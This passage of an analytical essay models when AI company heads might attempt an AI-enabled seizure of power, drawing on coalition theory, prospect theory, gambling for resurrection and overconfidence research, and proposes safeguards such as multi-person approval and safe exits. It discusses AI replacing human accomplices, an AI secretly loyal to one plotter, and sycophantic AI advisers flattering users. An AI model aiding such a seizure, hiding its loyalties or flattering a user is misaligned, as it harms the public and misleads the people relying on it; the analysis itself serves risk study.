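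There is evidence that accomplices can sometimes trust each other. Meng and Paine report in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels tend to last a very long time. To win a long war, rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control, and years of fighting together make later promises to share power credible. The founders of an AI company may also have worked together for years. But OpenAI's founders distrusted each other's ambitions by 2017, and a leader who relies on AI may never have to give anyone else real control.

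### When partners expel each other

Even without a single leader, some of the partners could expel the others and divide up the expelled partners' shares, as Bostrom's hundred conspirators could. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) work out which groups are stable. Anyone considering an expulsion also has to ask whether they would survive the next one.

Suppose that any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, and that expelled members can't return. A partnership of two is nearly always unstable, because the stronger partner can expel the weaker. Three partners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safer. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, because the stronger could expel them next. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

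The strongest member of a coalition can still be expelled. If someone with a power of 10 joins a stable group of three with a combined power of 12, the three can expel the newcomer and remain stable. A newcomer with a power of 13 would have more than half of the total and could expel all three.

With ten partners of almost equal power, this rule leads to a group of seven. The seven can expel the other three, but no majority within the seven can expel the rest. Any such majority would go on to expel some of its own members, so those members would refuse to join it. Each remaining partner's share rises from a tenth to a seventh.

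If nobody knows in advance which seven of the ten partners will remain, each has a 70% chance of getting a seventh of the prize. With linear preferences, this is worth as much as a certain tenth, so the threat of expulsion doesn't discourage anyone from joining. With logarithmic preferences, the break-even probability rises from 69% to 98%.

The motive to expel partners also depends on preferences. The larger share is worth 43% more to a survivor with linear preferences, but only about 0.5% more to one with logarithmic preferences. Ten partners with modest wants might therefore trust each other, if each could be sure that the other nine also had modest wants. But when the odds of success are poor, the only people willing to join are those who gain most from cheating their partners.

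### The chance that somebody talks

A larger group is also more likely to contain someone who reveals the plot. If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of talking, the chance that nobody talks is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the group had to approach twenty people to find ten who would join, and those who refused were just as likely to talk, that chance falls to about 36%.

If exposure always means failure, a 60% chance of keeping the secret affects the calculation in the same way as a 60% chance of receiving one's share of the prize. With logarithmic preferences, joining would be a mistake even if keeping the secret guaranteed success. With linear preferences, joining would be worthwhile even if keeping the secret gave only about a 1 in 600 million chance of success.

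The 5% is an assumption, and members' decisions to talk are unlikely to be independent. A member who suspects that another is about to confess has a reason to confess first, in the hope of leniency. A member who starts to doubt the leader's promises has less to lose by talking.

The authorities could encourage conspirators to come forward by offering them a full pardon. If a pardon restored the 10²⁰ units that staying out would have brought, a member with logarithmic preferences would accept it once the chance of success fell below 69%. A member with linear preferences would refuse unless the chance was below one in a billion. Pardons would therefore work well on people who had joined in a moment of optimism, but badly on those who wanted to control galaxies. Either might still come forward out of conscience, which the calculation leaves out.

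### What AI does to the bargain

Forethought warns that AI could let a ruler replace even close supporters. A victorious ruler who could do this would no longer need Myerson's captains against the next challenger, and so would lose nothing by cheating them. Allies who foresee this will want their reward in advance or refuse to join.

AI systems could also serve a ruler better than human allies. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes how dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence, because they fear palace coups and the collapse of the coalition that supports them. A ruler with capable and reliably obedient AI would not have to choose between loyalty and competence, or justify the regime to its own officials. In the AXRP interview, Davidson pointed out that leaders who dismantle a democracy usually need an ideology that their supporters can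 rally behind, and that this need makes it harder to grab power openly.

AI's effect on the number of attempts depends on which kind of help it replaces first. If AI can do the work of governing while a seizure still requires people, those people have good reason to expect the leader to betray them, so plots should become harder to organise. Once AI can also do the work of seizing power, the leader no longer has to recruit anybody. AI could therefore make group seizures less likely for a period, then make lone seizures more likely. The first period might be very short, or might never happen if the same systems can do both kinds of work.

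AI might also help plotters trust each other, just as it might enforce a deal between a founder and a government. An AI that all ten partners controlled together could divide the prize as agreed and refuse orders from any one of them. It would serve the same purpose as Myerson's captains, and a leader who needed recruits would have reason to accept it. If this raised a partner's chance of receiving the promised share from 70% to 100%, the logarithmic threshold would fall from 99% to 69%.

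The partners would have to be sure that the AI wasn't secretly loyal to the leader. That is hard to check when the leader's company built it, and bringing in an outside expert would add one more person who might reveal the plot. Senior staff at an AI company could be easier to reassure than generals or officials, because they would be better able to inspect the system themselves.

### One person or several?

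Someone who seizes power alone keeps the whole prize and has no partners who could betray them. The attempt also requires only one willing person. Forethought thinks that sufficiently advanced AI could let the head of a company prepare a coup without any other human knowing.

Acting alone avoids sharing the prize, but it requires much more capable AI and complete trust in it. Nobody else would notice a mistake or question a bad plan, and people the leader might have recruited would be free to resist. Until AI can do nearly everything that accomplices do, a group will usually have the better chance of success. Whether that makes up for sharing the prize depends on what the leader wants.

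Suppose a founder would have a 60% chance of success alone and an 80% chance with nine equal partners, after allowing for leaks. With linear preferences, the founder would act alone, since a 60% chance of everything is worth more than an 80% chance of a tenth. With logarithmic preferences, acting alone is worth 18, staying out 20, and the group attempt 23.2, so the founder would join the group but would stay out rather than act alone. If the partners would accept very small shares, the founder with linear preferences would also choose the group.

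At the low odds that seem more realistic today, only people with nearly linear preferences would try to seize power, whether alone or with partners. They are the least willing to share equally and have the most to gain from expelling their partners, so a lone attempt becomes more likely as soon as the technology allows one.

Companies can make it harder for one person to seize power by requiring several people to approve important uses of AI. If two colleagues must agree and each independently has a 10% chance of going along with a seizure, the leader has a 1% chance of getting both to agree. The rule is far less effective if the leader chooses the two colleagues.

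## Do leaders who are falling behind take worse gambles?

Many people expect a company head who has just lost the lead, or is about to lose the job, to be more dangerous than one who is winning. Psychologists have found that people take gambles more readily, even bad ones, when they see themselves as losing. Political scientists have an explanation that involves no such bias. A leader who will lose office anyway has little left to lose, so a long shot can be a sensible choice for the leader even if it is terrible for everyone else. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, but they call for different remedies. A comfortable retirement should reassure a leader acting out of self-interest, but it may do little for one who can't bear to come second.

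### Gambling to avoid a loss

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised a theory of risky choice that they had first published in 1979. Prospect theory describes how people choose and makes no claim about how they ought to. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. This is often their present position, but it can also be one they used to have or expected to reach. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. With the median estimates from the 1992 experiment, the value of an outcome is

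Gain of x: x^0.88

Loss of x: −2.25 × x^0.88

People also treat probabilities unevenly. A change from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, affects their choices more than a change from 30% to 40%. The weight they give to a probability p is roughly

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is about 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is about 0.994. Their sum, 1.054, raised to the power 1/0.61 is about 1.090, and 0.060 divided by 1.090 is about 0.055. So a 1% chance counts like 5.5%. The same calculation for a 90% chance gives about 71%. These weights aren't mistakes about the odds, because the participants knew the odds exactly. They also differ in purpose from the weights in Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she offers as a theory of rational choice.

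The participants were 25 graduate students who made a long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, but a 95% chance at only $78. To avoid a 95% chance of losing $100, the median student would have accepted a sure loss of up to $84. That student would have gambled rather than accept a sure loss of $90, even though the gamble loses $95 on average.

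A company head who has fallen to second place may be in a similar position. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 60, and a failed attempt to seize power is worth 0. The table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, first if success only restores what the leader has lost and then if it brings much more.

| Value of success | Expected value | Reference point is second place | Reference point is first place |
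|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 86% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 7.5% | 5% |

A leader who has accepted second place sees a chance to gain 40 and a risk of losing 60. Loss aversion gives the possible loss extra weight, so the attempt needs an 86% chance of success to seem worthwhile. A leader who still thinks of first place as normal sees staying put as a certain loss of 40 and failure as a loss of 100. The loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 applies to both losses and cancels out, and the loss of 100 feels less than two and a half times as bad as the loss of 40. For this leader the attempt needs only a 51% chance of success, although the outcomes are the same.

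The reference point matters much less when success is worth 1,000. Wounded pride could therefore strongly motivate someone who mainly wants to be back on top, but it adds little motivation for someone who already values control of the future very highly.

Probability weighting can matter even for a leader who isn't behind. In the simplest example of a power seizure, staying put is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Under expected utility, a prize of 10 then requires a 10% chance of success. Under the 1992 estimates, with the present as the reference point, it requires about 16%, because loss aversion outweighs the extra weight given to a small chance. For a prize of a million, the required chance is one in a million under expected utility but only about one in 120 million under the 1992 estimates.

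That last figure comes from applying the formula far beyond its evidence. Tversky and Kahneman say it fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. A founder who neglected them wouldn't try to seize power. Prospect theory is therefore little help in predicting attempts at extremely long odds, and more help with attempts that have a chance of several per cent or better.

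Another weakness is that the theory doesn't specify the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they had no formal theory of framing. Second place might delight an executive who has never led the industry but humiliate one who led it last year. Anyone explaining a reckless decision afterwards can usually find a reference point that puts the leader at a loss, so the theory is informative only if someone identifies the reference point beforehand.

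### From students to company heads

Professionals depart from expected utility in similar ways. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations, 156 money managers considered payments that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones share index. In the first choice, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a gamble that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and either $75,000 or nothing if it rose further. The second choice removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index didn't rise by at least 30 points. Removing the same payment from both options shouldn't change which is better, but 77% now preferred the option that might pay $75,000. The other option had been especially attractive because it was certain, and removing the payment made it uncertain.

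Prospect theory predicts that people take risks for unlikely gains and to avoid likely losses, but are cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses. Of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, 22 showed this pattern. An earlier study found the same pattern in experienced oil executives, who were asked about large but hypothetical sums.

People still seem to give small chances extra weight when the stakes are higher. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata at Beijing University, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even with the largest payments, the students valued a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average payoff. They showed little caution about likely gains, which fits the theory less well. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this partly to the method, because the students named a selling price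 for each gamble and people tend to ask for more when selling.

The important claim for a leader who is falling behind is that people take risks to avoid losses, and the evidence for it is weaker. The students in Beijing could win money or receive nothing, but they could not lose any. The students in California received a flat $25 regardless of their choices, which Tversky and Kahneman defend by pointing to other experiments in which real payments made little difference. But losing an imaginary $400 is very different from losing a company, let alone going to prison. When failure could destroy them, people might plausibly become more careful or more desperate.

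Individual behaviour is also hard to predict. When students valued the same gamble on two different days, their answers had a correlation of only 0.55. Those who were more cautious about gains tended to be slightly bolder about losses. So a founder who is cautious while the company is winning may not be cautious when it is falling behind.

Tversky and Kahneman also mention research by Heath and Tversky in which people preferred betting on uncertain events in their own field to betting on chance devices with the same odds. A founder might prefer a gamble that depends on the company's technology to an equally good one that depends on voters or investors, even if the founder doesn't overrate the technology.

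Researchers have looked for the same psychology in political leaders. According to *Prospect theory*, an online encyclopedia entry, Rose McDermott applied the theory to American decisions, including those made during the Suez Crisis of 1956 and the attempt to rescue hostages in 1980. Case studies can show that a decision fits the theory, but a president facing a loss in foreign policy often faces losing office too, so it is difficult to separate pride from self-interest.

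### When the leader has nothing left to lose

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bad bet because one is already likely to lose one's position. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace it to the difficulty constituents have in controlling their leaders. Constituents usually know much less than a head of state about whether a war is worth fighting, so they have to judge the result instead of the decision, and they remove leaders whose wars go badly. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to keep fighting, because stopping means certain removal while continuing leaves some chance of a recovery.

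The formula for fear of a rival also applies here if we replace the rival's takeover with loss of office. If removal is certain, the break-even probability is (E − F) / (W − F), where E is the value of the leader's life after losing office. If the leader expects the same fate after losing office as after a failed seizure, E equals F, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success is enough to favor an attempt. Unlike the argument from the size of the long-term future, this doesn't require an enormous prize. The prize could be keeping an ordinary job, if losing it were bad enough.

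How badly leaders fare after losing office depends on how they leave. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) recorded what happened to 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003 in the year after they left office. He classed a departure as regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, as with an election defeat or a term limit, and irregular if it broke them, as with a coup. About 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Of the irregular group, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died.

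Suppose office is worth 1, a safe retirement 0.7 and punishment 0. A leader facing regular removal can expect about 0.64, and one facing irregular removal 0.14. Suppose also that both are certain to be removed unless they take a gamble, which keeps them in office if it succeeds and brings punishment if it fails. The gamble is worthwhile for the first leader if its chance of success is above about 64%, and for the second if it is above 14%.

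Goemans then estimated separately how international conflict affected the risk of each kind of removal. Leaders who started a conflict had a lower risk of both, and the reduction was larger for irregular removal. Defeat in a crisis or war raised the risk of irregular removal but not of regular removal. Victory had weak and inconsistent effects. The results suggest that leaders who fear a coup have the most to gain from starting a conflict. Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 may be an example, since people at the time believed he was mainly trying to deal with a threat from his own army.

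These are correlations, and Goemans notes that some leaders may choose war because they already expect removal, which would distort the estimates. Evidence for the wider idea that leaders start wars to escape trouble at home is also weak. Some studies find that unpopular governments behave more aggressively, while others find no connection. Goemans argues that the findings conflict because the studies group leaders who would retire quietly after losing office with leaders who might be killed.

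His explanation of coups after lost wars is closer to a power seizure. Officers who performed badly can expect reforms to end their careers, and a coup may prevent those reforms. But defeat also makes a government look incompetent and helps its opponents act together. The higher risk of irregular removal after a defeat could come from either effect, so it doesn't show how often officers seize power to save themselves.

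Most company heads are more like politicians who leave office through the normal process. A dismissed chief executive usually keeps their freedom and a great deal of money, so the threat of dismissal alone gives them little reason to risk prison. The exceptions are those who expect dismissal to expose a crime, including secret preparations to seize power, since leaving quietly may be almost as dangerous for them as a failed attempt.

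In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) present a model of war in which leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office has milder consequences. They report that the theory successfully predicts involvement in war among different kinds of non-democratic regime.

### How a cautious person can become a gambler

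Leaders who care only about keeping office can become risk-seeking without any of the psychology in prospect theory. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model a leader who needs the support of more than half of a selectorate. Let s be the chance that any one member supports the leader, which rises steadily as the result of a conflict improves. With n members, the model approximates the leader's chance of staying in office as

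Φ(√n × (s − 1/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance above or below the average into a probability. The curve is S-shaped. Far below half support, a small improvement hardly helps. Near half, it helps a great deal, and far above half it again makes little difference.

The same leader would rationally gamble when behind and play safe when ahead. Suppose there are 200 members and the current course would give the leader 40% support. The formula puts the chance of survival at about 8%. A risky plan with an even chance of producing 55% or 25% support would leave average support unchanged but raise the chance of survival to about 38%. If the leader had 60% support instead, an equally risky plan leading to 75% or 45% would lower the chance of survival from 92% to about 62%.

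In the full model, the winning side can offer the losing side a settlement to prevent such a gamble. It offers enough to settle if the outcome matters more to its own selectorate than to the losing side's, because its leader is then more exposed. If the reverse is true, it prefers to let the losing side gamble.

Goemans and Fey compare this with Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders knew it would probably bring the United States into the war, but they also believed they had no prospect of success if they fought on past 1917. A disappointing peace would leave the population with higher taxes and no reward for its sacrifices, and the leaders feared this would cause a revolution. They could have offered political reform instead, but many of them dreaded losing their privileges at least as much as military defeat.

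British leaders could also satisfy the public by extending the vote, which they were willing to do, and they expected to win. Although they knew about the danger from submarines, they demanded terms they knew Germany would reject. On this account, the Germans gambled because they would have lost their position under almost any settlement on offer. The British let them gamble because preventing it would have required too large a concession.

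Goemans and Fey use the case to show that their mechanism can operate, not to test how common it is. The case also fits prospect theory, since German leaders were far short of the victory they had hoped for. Studying people who are falling behind but whose jobs are safe, such as founders with a permanent majority of the votes, would better separate the explanations. If such founders still take worse gambles after losing the lead, fear of dismissal can't be the reason. They could still fear bankruptcy, so the comparison would work best among companies with plenty of money.

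### Close behind is more dangerous than far behind

Falling behind makes trying to seize power more attractive but usually less likely to succeed. Three hypothetical company heads each value ruling at 5, their present position at 1, and either losing that position or failing in a seizure at 0. The chances in the table are invented to show how motive and means combine.

| Position | Chance of losing everything by waiting | Break-even probability | Actual chance of success |
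|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Close second | 60% | 8% | 10% |
| Far behind | 95% | 1% | 0.5% |

Only the company head in a close second place has good reason to try to seize power. The one in first place has the best chance of success but too much to lose, and one who is far behind is desperate but has almost no chance. The risk may therefore be greatest when a leader still has most of the means to seize power but can see that they will lose them. A board that has decided to dismiss a chief executive might reasonably worry more about the time before the dismissal takes effect than about the years after it.

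Prospect theory and gambling for resurrection differ on when a leader is most dangerous. If leaders gamble for resurrection, they are calculating, so the danger depends on how likely removal is and what would follow, and it can rise before anything has gone wrong. If prospect theory is right, they are reacting to a loss, so the danger should be highest after an obvious setback and fall as they get used to their new position. A leader who never accepts second place might then remain dangerous for years, even with a secure job and no enemies.

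A safe way out would remove the motive for seizing power for all three leaders in the table. If losing their position left each of them with 0.8 instead of nothing, the close second's break-even probability would rise from 8% to 17.6%, and that of the leader far behind from 1% to 16.2%. But leniency towards leaders who had tried and failed would have the opposite effect. If a failed seizure also left the close second with 0.5, their break-even probability would fall from 17.6% to about 8.4%, and the attempt would be worthwhile again.

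A generous exit, like fear of a rival, makes little difference to a leader who values ruling a million times as much as ordinary life. It might also fail to satisfy a leader who wanted to be first, because a pension would not restore their rank.

A company head who is falling behind can also take gambles other than seizing power, such as cutting safety testing, releasing a system early or spending the company's remaining money on an unproven idea. In Goemans and Fey's terms, these choices widen the range of possible results, which is what a losing leader needs. They are much easier than overthrowing a government and often legal, and no one has to think of themselves as a criminal to make them. In Tan's model of an AI race, even risk-neutral players may deploy a dangerous system to avoid coming second. A leader who would also lose their job by coming second has a further reason to deploy it,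 and most leaders in that position would probably try a reckless launch long before they considered a coup.

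## Do founders overestimate their chances?

In most of the earlier examples, the leader knew the true odds of success. Real founders have to guess them, and a bad guess can lead even someone with no unusual appetite for risk or power into an attempt that makes no sense by their own standards. Suppose staying put is worth 1, ruling is worth 10 and failure is worth 0, so the break-even probability is 10%. The true chance of success is 5%, but the leader believes it is 20%. The leader then calculates that the attempt is worth 2, twice as much as staying put, but its actual expected value is 0.5, half as much as staying put.

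Overestimating the chance of success matters most for people with modest ambitions. Someone who values ruling a million times as much as ordinary life would go ahead whether that chance was 5% or 20%.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. Overplacement means wrongly thinking one is better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that an estimate is right. For example, when researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time.

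People can make one of these errors without the other. On difficult tasks, they tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves below others. Most people think they are worse than average at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study, the average student expected only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others.

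Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance, so they sensibly combine it with what they expected beforehand. They know even less about others, so they rely more on prior expectations when judging them. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten questions right, but the quiz is very hard and everyone gets one. She might guess that she got three and the others got four, which overestimates her own score but still puts her last.

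The same reasoning can produce the leader's mistake. Imagine a founder who is used to projects that succeed half the time, and whose honest impression of a seizure suggests the true chance of 5%. If the founder gives the old expectation a third of the weight, the estimate is 20%. Suppose a rival is certain to make an attempt and also has a 5% chance. Knowing less about the rival, the founder gives the old expectation two-thirds of the weight and arrives at 35%. If the rival's victory would leave the founder with nothing, the founder's break-even probability falls from 10% to 6.5%. The founder therefore overestimates both chances, and both errors favour an attempt.

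Overprecision works differently, because it makes finding out more seem pointless. A leader whose best guess is 20% might recognise that the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while finding out first and acting only if the chance is 38% is worth 2.4, so the leader should investigate. A leader who is sure that the chance lies between 15% and 25% would act anywhere in that range, and so has no reason to investigate.

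Someone who makes one of these errors in business may not make it elsewhere. In a conference poster, Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence at forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable from task to task. Overprecision may be more of a fixed trait, depending on how researchers measure it. In *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) combined 62 studies and found that the three kinds of overconfidence had different effects at different stages of starting a business.

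### What business owners expect

The best-known evidence about founders is a 1985 survey by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, published in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). They asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to rate their odds of success from 0 to 10. The average answer was 8.1 out of 10, and a third of the owners chose 10. The same people gave an average of 5.9 for "any business like yours". Only 5% rated their own chances below those of similar businesses, while 68% rated them higher.

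Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The owners' optimism was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Education, experience, starting capital and similar factors together explained only 1% or 2% of the differences in their answers.

This looks like both overestimation and overplacement, but the survey has weaknesses. Cooper and his co-authors had no data on how these businesses turned out, and some of the older statistics count an owner who sells a thriving shop as a failure. The typical owner had also been in business for a year and was working 60 hours a week. People tend to speak more favorably of a choice after making it, so the answers may exaggerate how confident the owners were when they decided to start.

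Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, avoided several of these problems. Over five years they collected sales forecasts from 6,594 American firms and checked them against records from the company that processed the firms' payments. Owners could earn up to $400 for coming within 10% of their actual sales over the next three months, but only 18% of forecasts were that close. On average the forecasts were 16% too high, and owners expected the variance of their errors to be about half what it was. If errors follow a bell curve, underestimating the variance that much would, even without the excess optimism, make a 90% range contain the truth only about three-quarters of the time.

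An average error of 16% is far smaller than the fourfold error in the worked example, but those owners were predicting next quarter's sales and had last quarter's figures to go on. People starting something new have less experience to help them predict whether it will happen at all. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares what people expected when they applied to start 17 million businesses with what happened. On average, the applicants overestimated how many people they would employ, mainly because many who expected to become employers never did. Those who expected to hire and did so usually ended up with more staff than they had predicted. An attempt to seize power also either works or doesn't, so errors about getting started at all may be the more relevant kind.

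Founders might be too optimistic even if people in general were not. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* points out that people who give up other opportunities to start a business tend to be the ones who overrate it. Suppose 1,000 people consider a venture with a 5% chance of success, and 800 of them put the chance at 2% while 200 put it at 17%. Their average estimate is right. But if the break-even probability is 10%, only the 200 go ahead, and all of them have overestimated the chance of success more than threefold.

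### Entering a crowded market

In a 1999 experiment, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overplacement leads too many people to enter a market. Participants decided simultaneously whether to enter. The market had room for a set number of winners, who shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four winners, nine entrants would together break even, and ten would lose money overall. The experimenters ranked entrants by chance in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or trivia in others.

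More people entered when skill mattered, and the effect was stronger in sessions whose participants had volunteered knowing that skill would count. These volunteers seem to have overlooked that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason, an error Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. The head of an AI company could make the same error by expecting to win through brilliance and determination, since most rivals who run AI companies are brilliant and determined too.

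Grieco and Hogarth attribute excess entry to the preference for betting on one's own field that Heath and Tversky found, rather than to overconfidence. They base this on their own experiment.

### Chief executives who bet on themselves

The owners in these surveys mostly ran small businesses, and the average firm in the sales-forecast study had six employees. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) inferred how confident the heads of large companies were from when they cashed in their stock options. Companies pay chief executives partly in options to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious executive should cash in the options once they are valuable enough. One who keeps holding them probably expects the share price to keep rising.

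Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. By their strictest measure, which required holding an option into its final year, 85 of 661 chief executives were overconfident. By a looser measure, which covered only executives who had repeatedly had valuable options to cash in, 58 of 113 were. The executives who held on did no better on average than if they had cashed in and bought a broad share index, and they beat the index only 46% of the time, which suggests that they were not acting on inside knowledge.

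Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, used the same approach to study takeovers of other companies. The odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for overconfident chief executives. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's shares falling 0.9% on average over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for buyers run by other chief executives. A second measure of overconfidence, based on whether the business press described an executive as confident or cautious, gave similar results.

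These are correlations, and buying a company is very different from overthrowing a government. Still, overconfident executives believe they are serving their shareholders, so tying their pay more closely to the share price would not correct their overconfidence. Similarly, a harsher penalty for a failed coup does little to deter someone who is sure of winning, even if they are wrong.

The effect on takeovers was also largest when the company could pay without raising outside money. Lenders and new investors can refuse to back a bad deal, or charge so much that the executive drops it. Accomplices can stop a coup in a similar way, but only while the leader still needs them.

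### Founders who expected to fail

Elon Musk has said that he gave SpaceX and Tesla each less than a 10% chance of succeeding when they began. In a 2014 interview with *60 Minutes*, he said he had thought Tesla would most likely fail, but that something important enough was worth trying anyway. If he remembers correctly, he did not overestimate his chances but was willing to act on poor odds. That willingness differs from overconfidence and calls for a different response.

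| Leader | True chance | Believed chance | Break-even | Decision | If told the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 5% | 20% | 10% | Attempts | Holds back |
| Knows the odds, wants the prize badly | 5% | 5% | 1% | Attempts | Still attempts |
| Underconfident | 15% | 5% | 10% | Holds back | Attempts |

Better information stops only the overconfident leader, and would push the underconfident one into an attempt.

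A founder's willingness to start a company at 10% odds also doesn't show that they would try to seize power at the same odds. A failed start-up usually leaves its founder free, employable and often still rich. If the founder's current life is worth 1, success 3 and failure 0.9, starting the company makes sense at any chance of success above about 5%. If failure meant losing everything, and so was worth 0, someone with the same preferences would need a chance above about 33%.

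Musk described these odds after both companies had succeeded, when long odds made the achievement more impressive. His account is also subject to survivorship bias. If 1,000 founders each started two companies with an independent 10% chance of success, about ten would succeed with both, and those are the founders who would be interviewed. Two successes against such odds could reflect luck as easily as skill, but the founder would be hard to convince of that. As Malmendier and Tate note, people tend to credit good results to their own actions and blame bad ones on luck. So a founder might judge the odds of the first two ventures realistically and then become overconfident about the third.

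### Why experience may not correct the error

People can learn to judge probabilities by making many forecasts and quickly finding out the results. Nobody can do this for an AI-enabled seizure of power, because nobody has tried one yet. A leader could look at military coups, hostile takeovers or ambitious start-ups, but these comparisons give different odds, and a leader who wants to go ahead can choose the most encouraging one. The first real feedback would come from the attempt itself, too late to change the decision.

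Even plentiful feedback may not stop owners from making predictable mistakes. Those in Bloom and his co-authors' study kept making them although they could check their sales at any time. Among firms that answered at least eight times, more than 30% of the variation in errors came from lasting differences between firms. The researchers tried four remedies. Showing owners their recent sales helped a little, and the largest reward cut average optimism by about three-quarters, but neither improvement lasted into later rounds. Training and imagining alternative scenarios had no measurable effect.

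The success of the reward suggests that some of the optimism was a habit that owners could drop when they were paid to be accurate. Someone risking prison has a much stronger reason to be accurate than someone hoping for $400. Large companies are also more likely to have professional sales forecasters. In a survey that the study cites, 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had them, compared with 7% of the smallest firms. But a chief executive planning a coup would need to keep it secret, and so couldn't ask the company's forecasters to estimate its chances.

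### When one mistake is enough

If several people could each try to seize power on their own, only one of them has to misjudge the odds for an attempt to happen. Suppose ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an attempt is worthwhile. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They considered people who all want to do good but disagree about whether an action, such as publishing dangerous research, would help. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so the group acts more often than it should even if its members are right on average. In a group of ten, each member would have to cut their own risk of error from 10% to about 1% to reduce the group's risk from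 65% to 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think. This advice can greatly change how confident an altruist should be about seizing power. Suppose the altruist starts out undecided about whether an attempt would be good for the world, and is right about such questions 90% of the time. After concluding that it would be good, the altruist can be 90% confident. But if two equally good judges have independently concluded the opposite, that confidence should fall to 10%. In practice nobody announces that they have considered a coup and decided against it, so the altruist would have to infer this from other people's restraint, and some of those people may have held back only because they lack the means.

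A selfish leader has no such reason to defer. The others' restraint is weak evidence about whether ruling would suit that leader, although it may be a sign that seizing power is harder than it looks.

The 65% figure depends on assumptions that are easy to dispute. Few people may have the means to seize power, and with three instead of ten the figure falls to 27%. Many would refuse on moral grounds whatever they thought of the odds. If each of the ten had only a one-in-five chance of acting on a favourable estimate, the figure would fall to 18%. Repeated opportunities would raise it, but by less than if people's errors were independent each year, since the same people tend to repeat the same mistakes.

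Errors may also be correlated, because company heads read the same forecasts and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of an attempt would be only 10%. With a weaker correlation, suppose there is a 20% chance of a wave of excitement in which each leader has a 30% chance of misjudging, and that otherwise each has a 5% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one attempt is about 52%. During the excitement, though, three leaders on average would misjudge at once, and each would have good reason to fear the others.

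Most of these mistaken attempts would fail. If each had a true 5% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent leaders made an attempt, but only about a 5% chance that one succeeded. Overconfidence therefore adds many more failed coups than dictatorships, though a failed coup with advanced AI might also do great damage.

### Would an AI adviser tell the truth?

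Cooper and his co-authors advised new owners to consult outsiders who could judge their prospects objectively. A leader with a secret plan can't safely do that, but could ask an AI. If the AI forecasts well, it might tell the leader what no employee would dare to, since it has no career to protect. But AI systems often flatter their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, so it might instead tell the leader what he or she wants to hear.

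*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how flattery can mislead even a careful thinker. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Ordinary chatbots had much the same effect as ones told to confirm the user's guess. Both made people less likely to find the rule and more confident. People who saw random examples of the rule did better, because some examples contradicted their guesses.

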